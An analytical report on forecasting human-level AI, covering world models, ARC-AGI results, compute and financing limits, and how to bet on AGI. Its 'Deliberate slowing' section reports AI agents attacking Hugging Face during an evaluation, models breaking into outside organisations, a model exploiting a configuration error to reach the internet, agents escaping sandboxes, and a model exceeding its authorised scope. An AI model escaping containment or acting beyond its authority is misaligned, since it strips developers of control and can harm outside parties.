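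In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues teach a model new skills by updating its weights. They use distillation with the same model as teacher and student, but give only the teacher a demonstration of the new skill in its context. Because the student trains on its own attempts, the updates disturb its other abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning does. They report that a single model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. Learning a few skills from prepared demonstrations still falls far short of learning from a year in a job, where nobody marks which events are lessons. But the method is a familiar kind of deep learning, so the gap may close without a new paradigm.

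### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models learn from the wrong material and predict the wrong thing. He has said that merely scaling them up will not produce human-level AI. A world model, in this argument, is whatever lets a person or machine predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf will move. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. A network E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network P learns to make

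‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

small, where x is the present observation, a an action and y what follows. Unpredictable details can drop out of the summary. (Training needs some safeguard against a useless solution in which E gives the same numbers for everything and the error is zero.) To act, the system tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal.

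The best-known product of this programme is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and a version for robots learned the effects of actions from only 62 hours of robot recordings. That version controlled robot arms in laboratories it had no data from. Meta reported that, when given pictures of the goal, it succeeded 65 to 80% of the time at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere. These results are impressive for so little robot data, but Transformer notes that planning inside such models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to extend the approach to general models of cause and effect.

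JEPA is a form of deep learning, so if AMI Labs used it to build human-level AI, LeCun would have won his argument about language models, but a bet against deep learning would still lose.

Language models may also have world models. After GPT-5's release in 2025, Marcus pointed out that it still had trouble following the rules of chess, which a player with a proper model of the board would not have. Scott Alexander had already answered this type of argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He thinks people have no separate module for modelling the world either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to a world model when they work well. When he put some of Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, the child did only a little better than the GPT model of the time.

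Experiments on small networks support both sides. They show that networks do learn internal models, but also that a network with a bad model can score very well on familiar cases. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on written lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity encoded the position on the board. When they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on New York taxi routes, and it gave nearly perfect directions. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%, because the street map implicit in its answers looked little like the real one.

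### Chollet's tests of adaptation

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is an average over many tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

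A system scores highly if it learns to handle situations unlike those it has encountered, with little practice or built-in knowledge.

Chollet designed his tests, called ARC-AGI, to limit how much any solver can rely on prior knowledge and experience. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition. When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, the leading models scored in the low single digits.

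Teams in the competition must run their systems without internet access and on limited hardware. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, reported that the best of 1,455 teams reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. On 4 December 2026 it announced a winning score of 91.25%, and four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*). Commercial models had reached this level sooner. By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called the first two versions of ARC-AGI effectively saturated.

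Much of the gain came from what the 2025 technical report calls refinement loops. A system proposes a rule, often as a short program, tests it on the example pairs, and revises it until it fits. The examples in each puzzle let the system check its rule, like the tests used to reward a coding model. This helps explain why progress was so fast. It also limits what the scores imply about work without quick checks, such as a manager's choice of a strategy when they won't know for years whether it was right.

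ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, removes the worked examples. The player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by acting. It therefore tests intervention in Pearl's sense. The test is an easy one, because the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a single trial is enough. The score depends on whether the player finishes and on how few actions it takes. People can solve every game, but at launch all frontier models scored below 1%.

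Scores rose over the next few months. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Why Astra has two scores

With both harnesses the same model played the same kind of game, but it had a different memory. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation explains that its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it still fits into the context. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

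| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

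With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without the adapter. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so condensing the conversation may account for most of the gain. ARC Prize's published scores do not separate the effects of the two features.

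The harness explains only part of the improvement. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mixes the two harnesses, as The Next Web notes. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, an eightfold improvement. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retained reasoning and compaction only tripled Sol's score, so Sol remained far from solving the test even with a better memory.

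Which figure is fairer depends on the question. A human player remembers the last move and the reason for it, so a test that removes the model's earlier reasoning puts it at an odd disadvantage, like Patel's saxophone students. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and is the same for all companies' models, and that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. Astra could learn these games, but it scored 37 points lower when everything it had learned had to pass through notes, and a model that works on a project for months would have to pass far more through them.

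ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even on games that a machine could solve.

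OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and claimed that the company had reached AGI (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). ARC Prize does not make that claim. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of a person's work is deciding what the goal should be. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that Astra's successor solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. That is one writer's judgement, backed by mostly negative feedback from other users, but a game with a single way to win would not reveal this weakness.

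ARC Prize's definition is also stricter than this report's in one respect. A system that needed enormous amounts of training for each profession, but eventually learned them all, would count as human-level AI here and fail Chollet's test. The foundation is now considering how to measure open-ended innovation. The next version of its test is not due until the first quarter of 2027, according to Alberto in *GPT-6 Astra Too Good*.

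### Who was right about symbols

Astra invented a shorthand while it played. In one game it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" to record the level and the position of a rotating part, and it listed planned moves such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize found these notes more precise and compact than other models' notes and called them symbolic world models.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this extraordinarily vindicating. He had argued for nearly a decade, often against hostile opposition, that AI needs explicit symbols and rules to represent the world, and now OpenAI's best model was using them. People who expect scaling to work can draw the opposite conclusion from the same notes. In their view, nobody had to build a symbolic component, because a large network learned to write symbols when they were useful, as it had learned to write English and Python.

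The two sides are partly answering different questions. Marcus was right if the question is whether hard planning benefits from explicit symbols. A further question is whether engineers have to design the symbolic part, and that one matters more for a forecast, because a design that nobody has yet thought of could take decades. Three kinds of system give different answers:

- Engineers write the symbolic part. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a solver with no neural network at all. It got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. Here symbolic design clearly added something.
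- The network writes a program and an ordinary computer runs it. In a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own maze solver, added rules for combat, and checked its predictions against what happened. A team called Tufa Labs won an interim ARC-AGI-3 prize in June 2026 with a small open language model that worked in a similar way, as ARC Prize reported. People designed the programming language and the harness, but the network built the model of the game.
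- The network writes notation and also does the reasoning with it. This is what Astra did with the Standard harness, and it is the best case for the scaling view, because the symbols were only text that the network produced and later read.

Even this evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI has not explained how it trained Astra to do this. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. If the training included thousands of similar games, or a method designed for writing such notes, then the skill depends more on human design than is apparent from the notes, and it may also be narrower. Marcus considers robustness the key open question. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

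Robustness is easier to test than credit. Researchers could change a game's rules halfway through, much as Vafa and colleagues closed streets, and see whether Astra corrects its notes or keeps playing by the old rules.

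## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

A sceptic can accept that deep learning with RL could learn to do everything people do and still expect progress to stall. The argument is that each gain in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, and that developers will run out of chips, text or money before they reach human-level AI.

### Why steady progress takes exponential growth

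Suppose that ability depends on training compute C as

ability = a + b × log₁₀ C.

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount, b, so steady gains require exponential growth in compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), as in the scaling law for pretraining, halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord used the same figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said developers had already halved the error once this way and that a second halving would need another millionfold increase. He thought a third was probably impossible.

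Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, although data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025. A separate analysis by Epoch AI, which put total growth at 4.2-fold, found yearly growth of 1.69-fold in the number of chips, 1.41-fold in the performance of each chip and 1.53-fold in the length of training runs. Scaling these up in proportion to give fivefold growth produces the following:

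| Source of growth | Factor per year | What limits it | When it would have to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.9 | Money, power, memory | Around 2030, unless the economy speeds up |
| Faster chips | 1.5 | Design and manufacturing | No clear date |
| Longer runs | 1.7 | Better technology for those who start later | Around 2027 |

Spending covers the first and third rows because developers pay for both chips and the time they use them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training large models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year.

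Run length has the nearest limit. Suppose a developer fixes a release date and starts training T years before it, with the chips and algorithms of the starting day. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times more computing per dollar, each year of waiting makes the technology about 4.05 times better. The useful work done by the release date is proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T),

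which is largest when T = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would lose to one that started later. This matches the estimate by Epoch AI, which expects run lengths to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The growth rate then falls in steps:

| What still grows | Compute growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Time for a millionfold increase |
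|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 9 years |
| Number and performance of chips | 2.9-fold | 2.1 years | 13 years |
| Performance of chips only | 1.5-fold | 5.4 years | 32 years |

### How much of the economy AI can take

The number of chips is the largest component, and it depends mostly on money. Leading developers still have some room to grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continue, they will have about 80% within five years.

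After that, they can grow only as fast as total production. To maintain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Suppose AI capital spending is 1% of world output in 2027 and the world economy grows 5% a year in money terms. The large technology companies have recently raised their capital spending by about 70% a year.

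| Year | AI's share if spending grows 70% a year | AI's share if spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 1% |
| 2029 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 2031 | 6.9% | 13% |
| 2033 | 18% | 48% |

Analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is for the largest data-centre companies to spend $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If all the equipment bought since 2020 stays in use, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, the companies' total computing power would grow 2.3-fold in 2026 and 1.5-fold in 2030. Epoch AI still sees no reason to expect a "wall", since companies with flat budgets would continue to add chips, buy better ones and train new models.

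### Power, memory, text and tasks

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity must grow 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so OpenAI and its suppliers would need to invest about $380 billion in the extra ten gigawatts.

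Money can't always buy capacity on time. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Epoch AI argues that larger projects also take longer to turn into products, and that investors will want to see returns from one before they pay for the next.

Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, accounted for 63% of component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52% in early 2024. Supply is still growing quickly, although the high costs suggest scarcity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, measured to account for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

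Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the supply of tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. These contracts cost much more than long-term ones and helped push the company into an operating loss. Commercial success can also slow training, because chips that are serving customers aren't available to train the next model.

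*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that the supply of natural text will run out around 2029. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text needed grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, reaching about 370 trillion tokens by 2029. The post also predicts that compute growth will become three to four times slower around then, so repeating the six years of scaling that followed ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

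RL environments are harder to count. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, but many of them may be running attempts at the same task. Developers also need new tasks as models master the old ones. Suppose a laboratory wants 10,000 new tasks that each take an expert a month, or 167 hours, and pays $100 an hour for one solution to each. That would cost $167 million, far less than the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But if time horizons double every four months and the tasks have to lengthen at the same rate, 10,000 new tasks would cost $10.7 billion two years later. Developers would then need models to write and check many of the tasks.

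### Investors' patience

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for the full year at $720 to $740 billion. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

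Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together spent more cash than they generated. The first three used up $45.2 billion, after generating $36.4 billion of free cash a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft generated $18.6 billion, which did not make up the difference. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value the day after they released these results, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. A week earlier, *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (The Business Times, 2026) quoted a fund manager as saying that investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex".

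After the fall, investors were evidently choosier, but they kept financing AI. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most that any company had raised by going public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares rose while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors bought them even though Goldman Sachs does not expect Anthropic to have positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030 (Mint, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*).

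Lenders were also willing to finance compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, guarantee much of this debt. For the chip debt, lenders asked for 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

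That analysis came out before the October sell-off, and the obligations have since become clearer. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The commitments run until 2045, and the company has to pay even if revenue falls short. A crash in AI shares, which people have also bet on, could end cheap finance within months, even if the training method was working well.

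### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how far a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's measure. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C).

Efficiency improves through experiments, which need computing power of their own, E:

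dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A rises, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Slower compute growth therefore slows algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training compute, and the growth rate of the time horizon falls in proportion. If run length stopped growing and compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.9-fold a year, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every six.

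They then used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, which is longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

These dates start from the old trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. On the four-month trend, the horizon would reach one month in 2027 at 50% success and in early 2028 at 80%, before most of the slowdown. A compute shortage would then mainly delay AI's ability to do projects that take people a year or more.

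The recent speedup also fits the model poorly. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four makes the growth rate 75% higher, but OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, with no sign of a matching acceleration. Something else must have sped up progress, and the move to RL is a plausible candidate. Whitfill and colleagues found a roughly constant relation between compute and time horizon within two families of models, with some flattening at the top, but they don't consider that evidence decisive.

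Ord also expects appreciable slowing, from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. Continued gains in 2026 therefore don't refute him.

### Doing more with the same budget

People who expect progress to continue reply that developers also get better at using what they have. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold. If chips also deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, a developer on a flat budget would gain the equivalent of about a fourfold increase in compute a year, with a range of 2.7- to 8-fold. The present rate is 15-fold, from fivefold growth in compute and threefold improvement in algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, flat budgets would cut the speed of progress roughly in half.

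That estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute, as in the model above, a flat budget would reduce the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to about 1.2-fold, and overall progress would slow to about a fifth of its present speed. Time horizons, which now double every four months, would then double about every 21 months.

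AI-assisted research could decide which of these estimates is closer. The model leaves out researchers' labour, human or AI, and so assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more chips. Anthropic disclosed in the filing covered by Financial Express that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), the company warns in its prospectus that using AI in research may make its models' abilities grow faster than its safety measures. METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, mostly because of AI, which supports the possibility that AI could speed up its own development without more chips. But METR also counted on growing compute, and AIs that do research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments.

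For a while, AI companies can fund growth from revenue instead of relying on patient investors. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion between the second and third quarters, and Mint reports an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October. If that tripled twice more, it would reach about $730 billion, roughly what the four technology giants plan to invest in 2026. But customers have to pay from their own budgets, so the size of the economy eventually limits revenue just as it limits investment.

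Synthetic data, which models generate for training, could relieve the shortage of text. AlphaProof generated nearly all of the proofs it trained on, and software rejected the invalid ones. In fields without such a check, a model that trains on its own writing may learn its mistakes, so synthetic data helps most where RL already works well.

### Deliberate slowing

Developers can also choose to slow down. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the RL training that prepares its latest models for deployment. In July, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it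 had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes.

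OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed quickly, and by 17 November it and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the top two scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

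None of this is evidence that the method is reaching its limits. The developers stopped training because their models did things they could not reliably control, not because further training had stopped improving results, and escaping from a sandbox takes considerable skill. A company might blame safety for shelving a disappointing model, and outsiders could not tell from the announcement, but GPT-6.2 Astra's high scores make that less likely here.

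Pauses can still affect a bet with a deadline. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or a fifth of a four-month doubling period, and a delay that short hardly matters over several years. But if a pause lasted five years, the sceptic could win the bet even if the method would otherwise have worked.

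## Choosing events that separate the two views

Anyone who bets directly on human-level AI needs a way to tell whether it has arrived. In September 2026, people who had seen the same results from the same model disagreed about whether human-level AI had arrived. Bettors can avoid much of this argument by choosing proxy events, checkable events that stand in for the larger claim. But some checkable events would not be evidence for either view.

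### The claims that AGI had arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reports that he described this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He promised 400,000 more GPUs in the same announcement, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia sells those chips, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

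In March, Huang had taken AGI to mean the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again* reports that in August he told investors Nvidia had achieved AGI, then called the milestone "senseless". His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company, and nobody had shown that Astra could build one.

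Diario TI reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had said that meeting eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester took the opposite view in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* and complained that several of the criteria look more like superintelligence. Nobody in this argument disputed Astra's test scores, so more scores would not have settled it.

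By the definition used here, AGI had not arrived, since OpenAI's agents still failed at most of its researchers' longer tasks. But someone who had bet on "AGI by 2027" without writing down a definition could now cite a respectable authority for either answer. The remedy is to bet on a test that people can run. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with such a test.

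### From a dispute to a list of events

The parties first write down what they mean by human-level AI and by a stall. Then each party, working alone, lists events that might happen by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, and assigns each event two probabilities, one if the present method keeps progressing and one if it stalls. They exchange lists, add their own probabilities for the other person's events, and keep the events for which each person's two probabilities are far apart. Working alone at the start keeps either party from copying the other's numbers.

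Suppose they agree that an event has a probability of 0.8 under continued progress and 0.4 under a stall. Its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the event is under one view than under the other, is 0.8/0.4 = 2. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a person's beliefs:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Someone who began at even odds moves to 2:1, or 67%, for continued progress if the event happens. If it does not happen, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the probability of continued progress falls to 25%. Other events have quite different effects on the same person:

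| Type of event | Probability if progress continues | Probability if the method stalls | Belief in continued progress if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the views | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% | 25% |
| Equally likely under both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| Easy task | 0.98 | 0.80 | 55% | 9% |
| Very hard task | 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% | 45% |

The running biped of 2018 belongs in the second row, because it would have surprised neither side.

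A proxy event also narrows the disagreement that people can bet on. Suppose a believer gives continued progress a 90% probability, a sceptic gives it 20%, and both accept the figures in the first row. The believer's probability for the event is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%, and the sceptic's is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48%. They are 70 points apart on continued progress but only 28 points apart on the event. The gap on the event equals the gap on continued progress multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities in the row. If those were 0.8 and 0.7, the gap on the event would be seven points, which hardly justifies a contract.

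Several events can shift a person's odds more than one event can, but only if they provide separate evidence. Three such events, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would take a person from even odds to 8:1, or a probability of 89%. Three mathematics benchmarks would shift the odds less, because a model that does well on one will probably do well on the others for the same reason.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

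The last two rows of the table explain why people draw such different lessons from AI's successes and failures. If models still can't do a task that most adults find easy when the deadline arrives, that is strong evidence of a stall. Success on such a task shows little, because a method can pass many easy tests and still stop well short of human-level AI. On a very hard task, success would be strong evidence for the believer, but failure would show little because both sides mostly expected it.

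Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave GPT-5.6 the simple task of moving his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". That is good evidence about the reliability of one model in 2026, but much weaker evidence of a stall in progress, because the believer never claimed that agents would already be reliable. A failure is strong evidence of a stall only if it still occurs at a date by which continued progress should have fixed it.

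Unfamiliar video games show how quickly such a failure can disappear. In April 2026, Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quoted a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, which said that a language model playing a game it has not seen faces "almost certain failure". Less than six months later, Astra had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness. When the test launched in March, Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. His foundation also said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Anyone who accepted both statements in March could therefore count the September result as progress towards AGI, but not as proof of it.

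Failures can also have causes unrelated to either view. Suppose there is a 10% chance, under either view, that nobody properly tests a model on the easy task before the deadline. If no model succeeds by then, belief in continued progress falls to 30% instead of 9%. Bettors who choose an easy task should therefore agree on who will run and pay for the test.

### What different events measure

Benchmark scores are easy to check and come with a date, but they depend on details that headlines leave out. The Decoder explains that ARC-AGI-3 scores a level by dividing the human action count by the model's and squaring the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the human reference needed 10 gets 1%, even though it finished the level. Hand-made software can also inflate a score. With a harness built for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar game. Marcus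 raises a larger objection in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that success on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

METR's time horizon combines many tasks into one number, but most of them are tasks that a program can score. A yes-or-no question about the horizon can also waste information. In December 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave a 90% chance that agents would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by the end of March 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. When forecasters already consider an event 90% likely, its happening can't change their views much, but its happening 13 months before the deadline might, so it is often better to bet on the date.

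Practical tasks come closest to testing the claim about human work, but someone has to judge the results, and few people publish careful records of having an AI agent do their errands. Public predictions about work also have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by mid-August. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The four incorrect ones were that radiologists would be obsolete, AI would write 90% of code, agents would join the workforce, and an AI would be smarter than any person. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, but the result is consistent with the gap between performance on tests and at work in OpenAI's own data.

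Revenue shows what customers will pay for and is hard to fake for long. But it can grow enormously from one narrow use, such as programming, and the figures can be surprisingly uncertain. In a survey in December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on Planned Obsolescence, predicted that the annualised revenue of leading AI companies would reach about $17 billion by December 2025. The survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. They had started from $4.5 billion, which implies 6.8-fold growth, but a friend of hers found a starting figure of about $6.4 billion, which implies 4.8-fold growth. That difference could decide a bet on the growth rate. Although Cotra underestimated revenue, she expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark that year.

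Share prices are harder still to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that he prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, because each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about one point to them. If investors expected AI to raise growth by 10 points, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, but Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, which would raise rates even if the method later stalled. Low real rates would show only that investors don't expect explosive growth. Investors could still expect a capable AI that firms adopt slowly.

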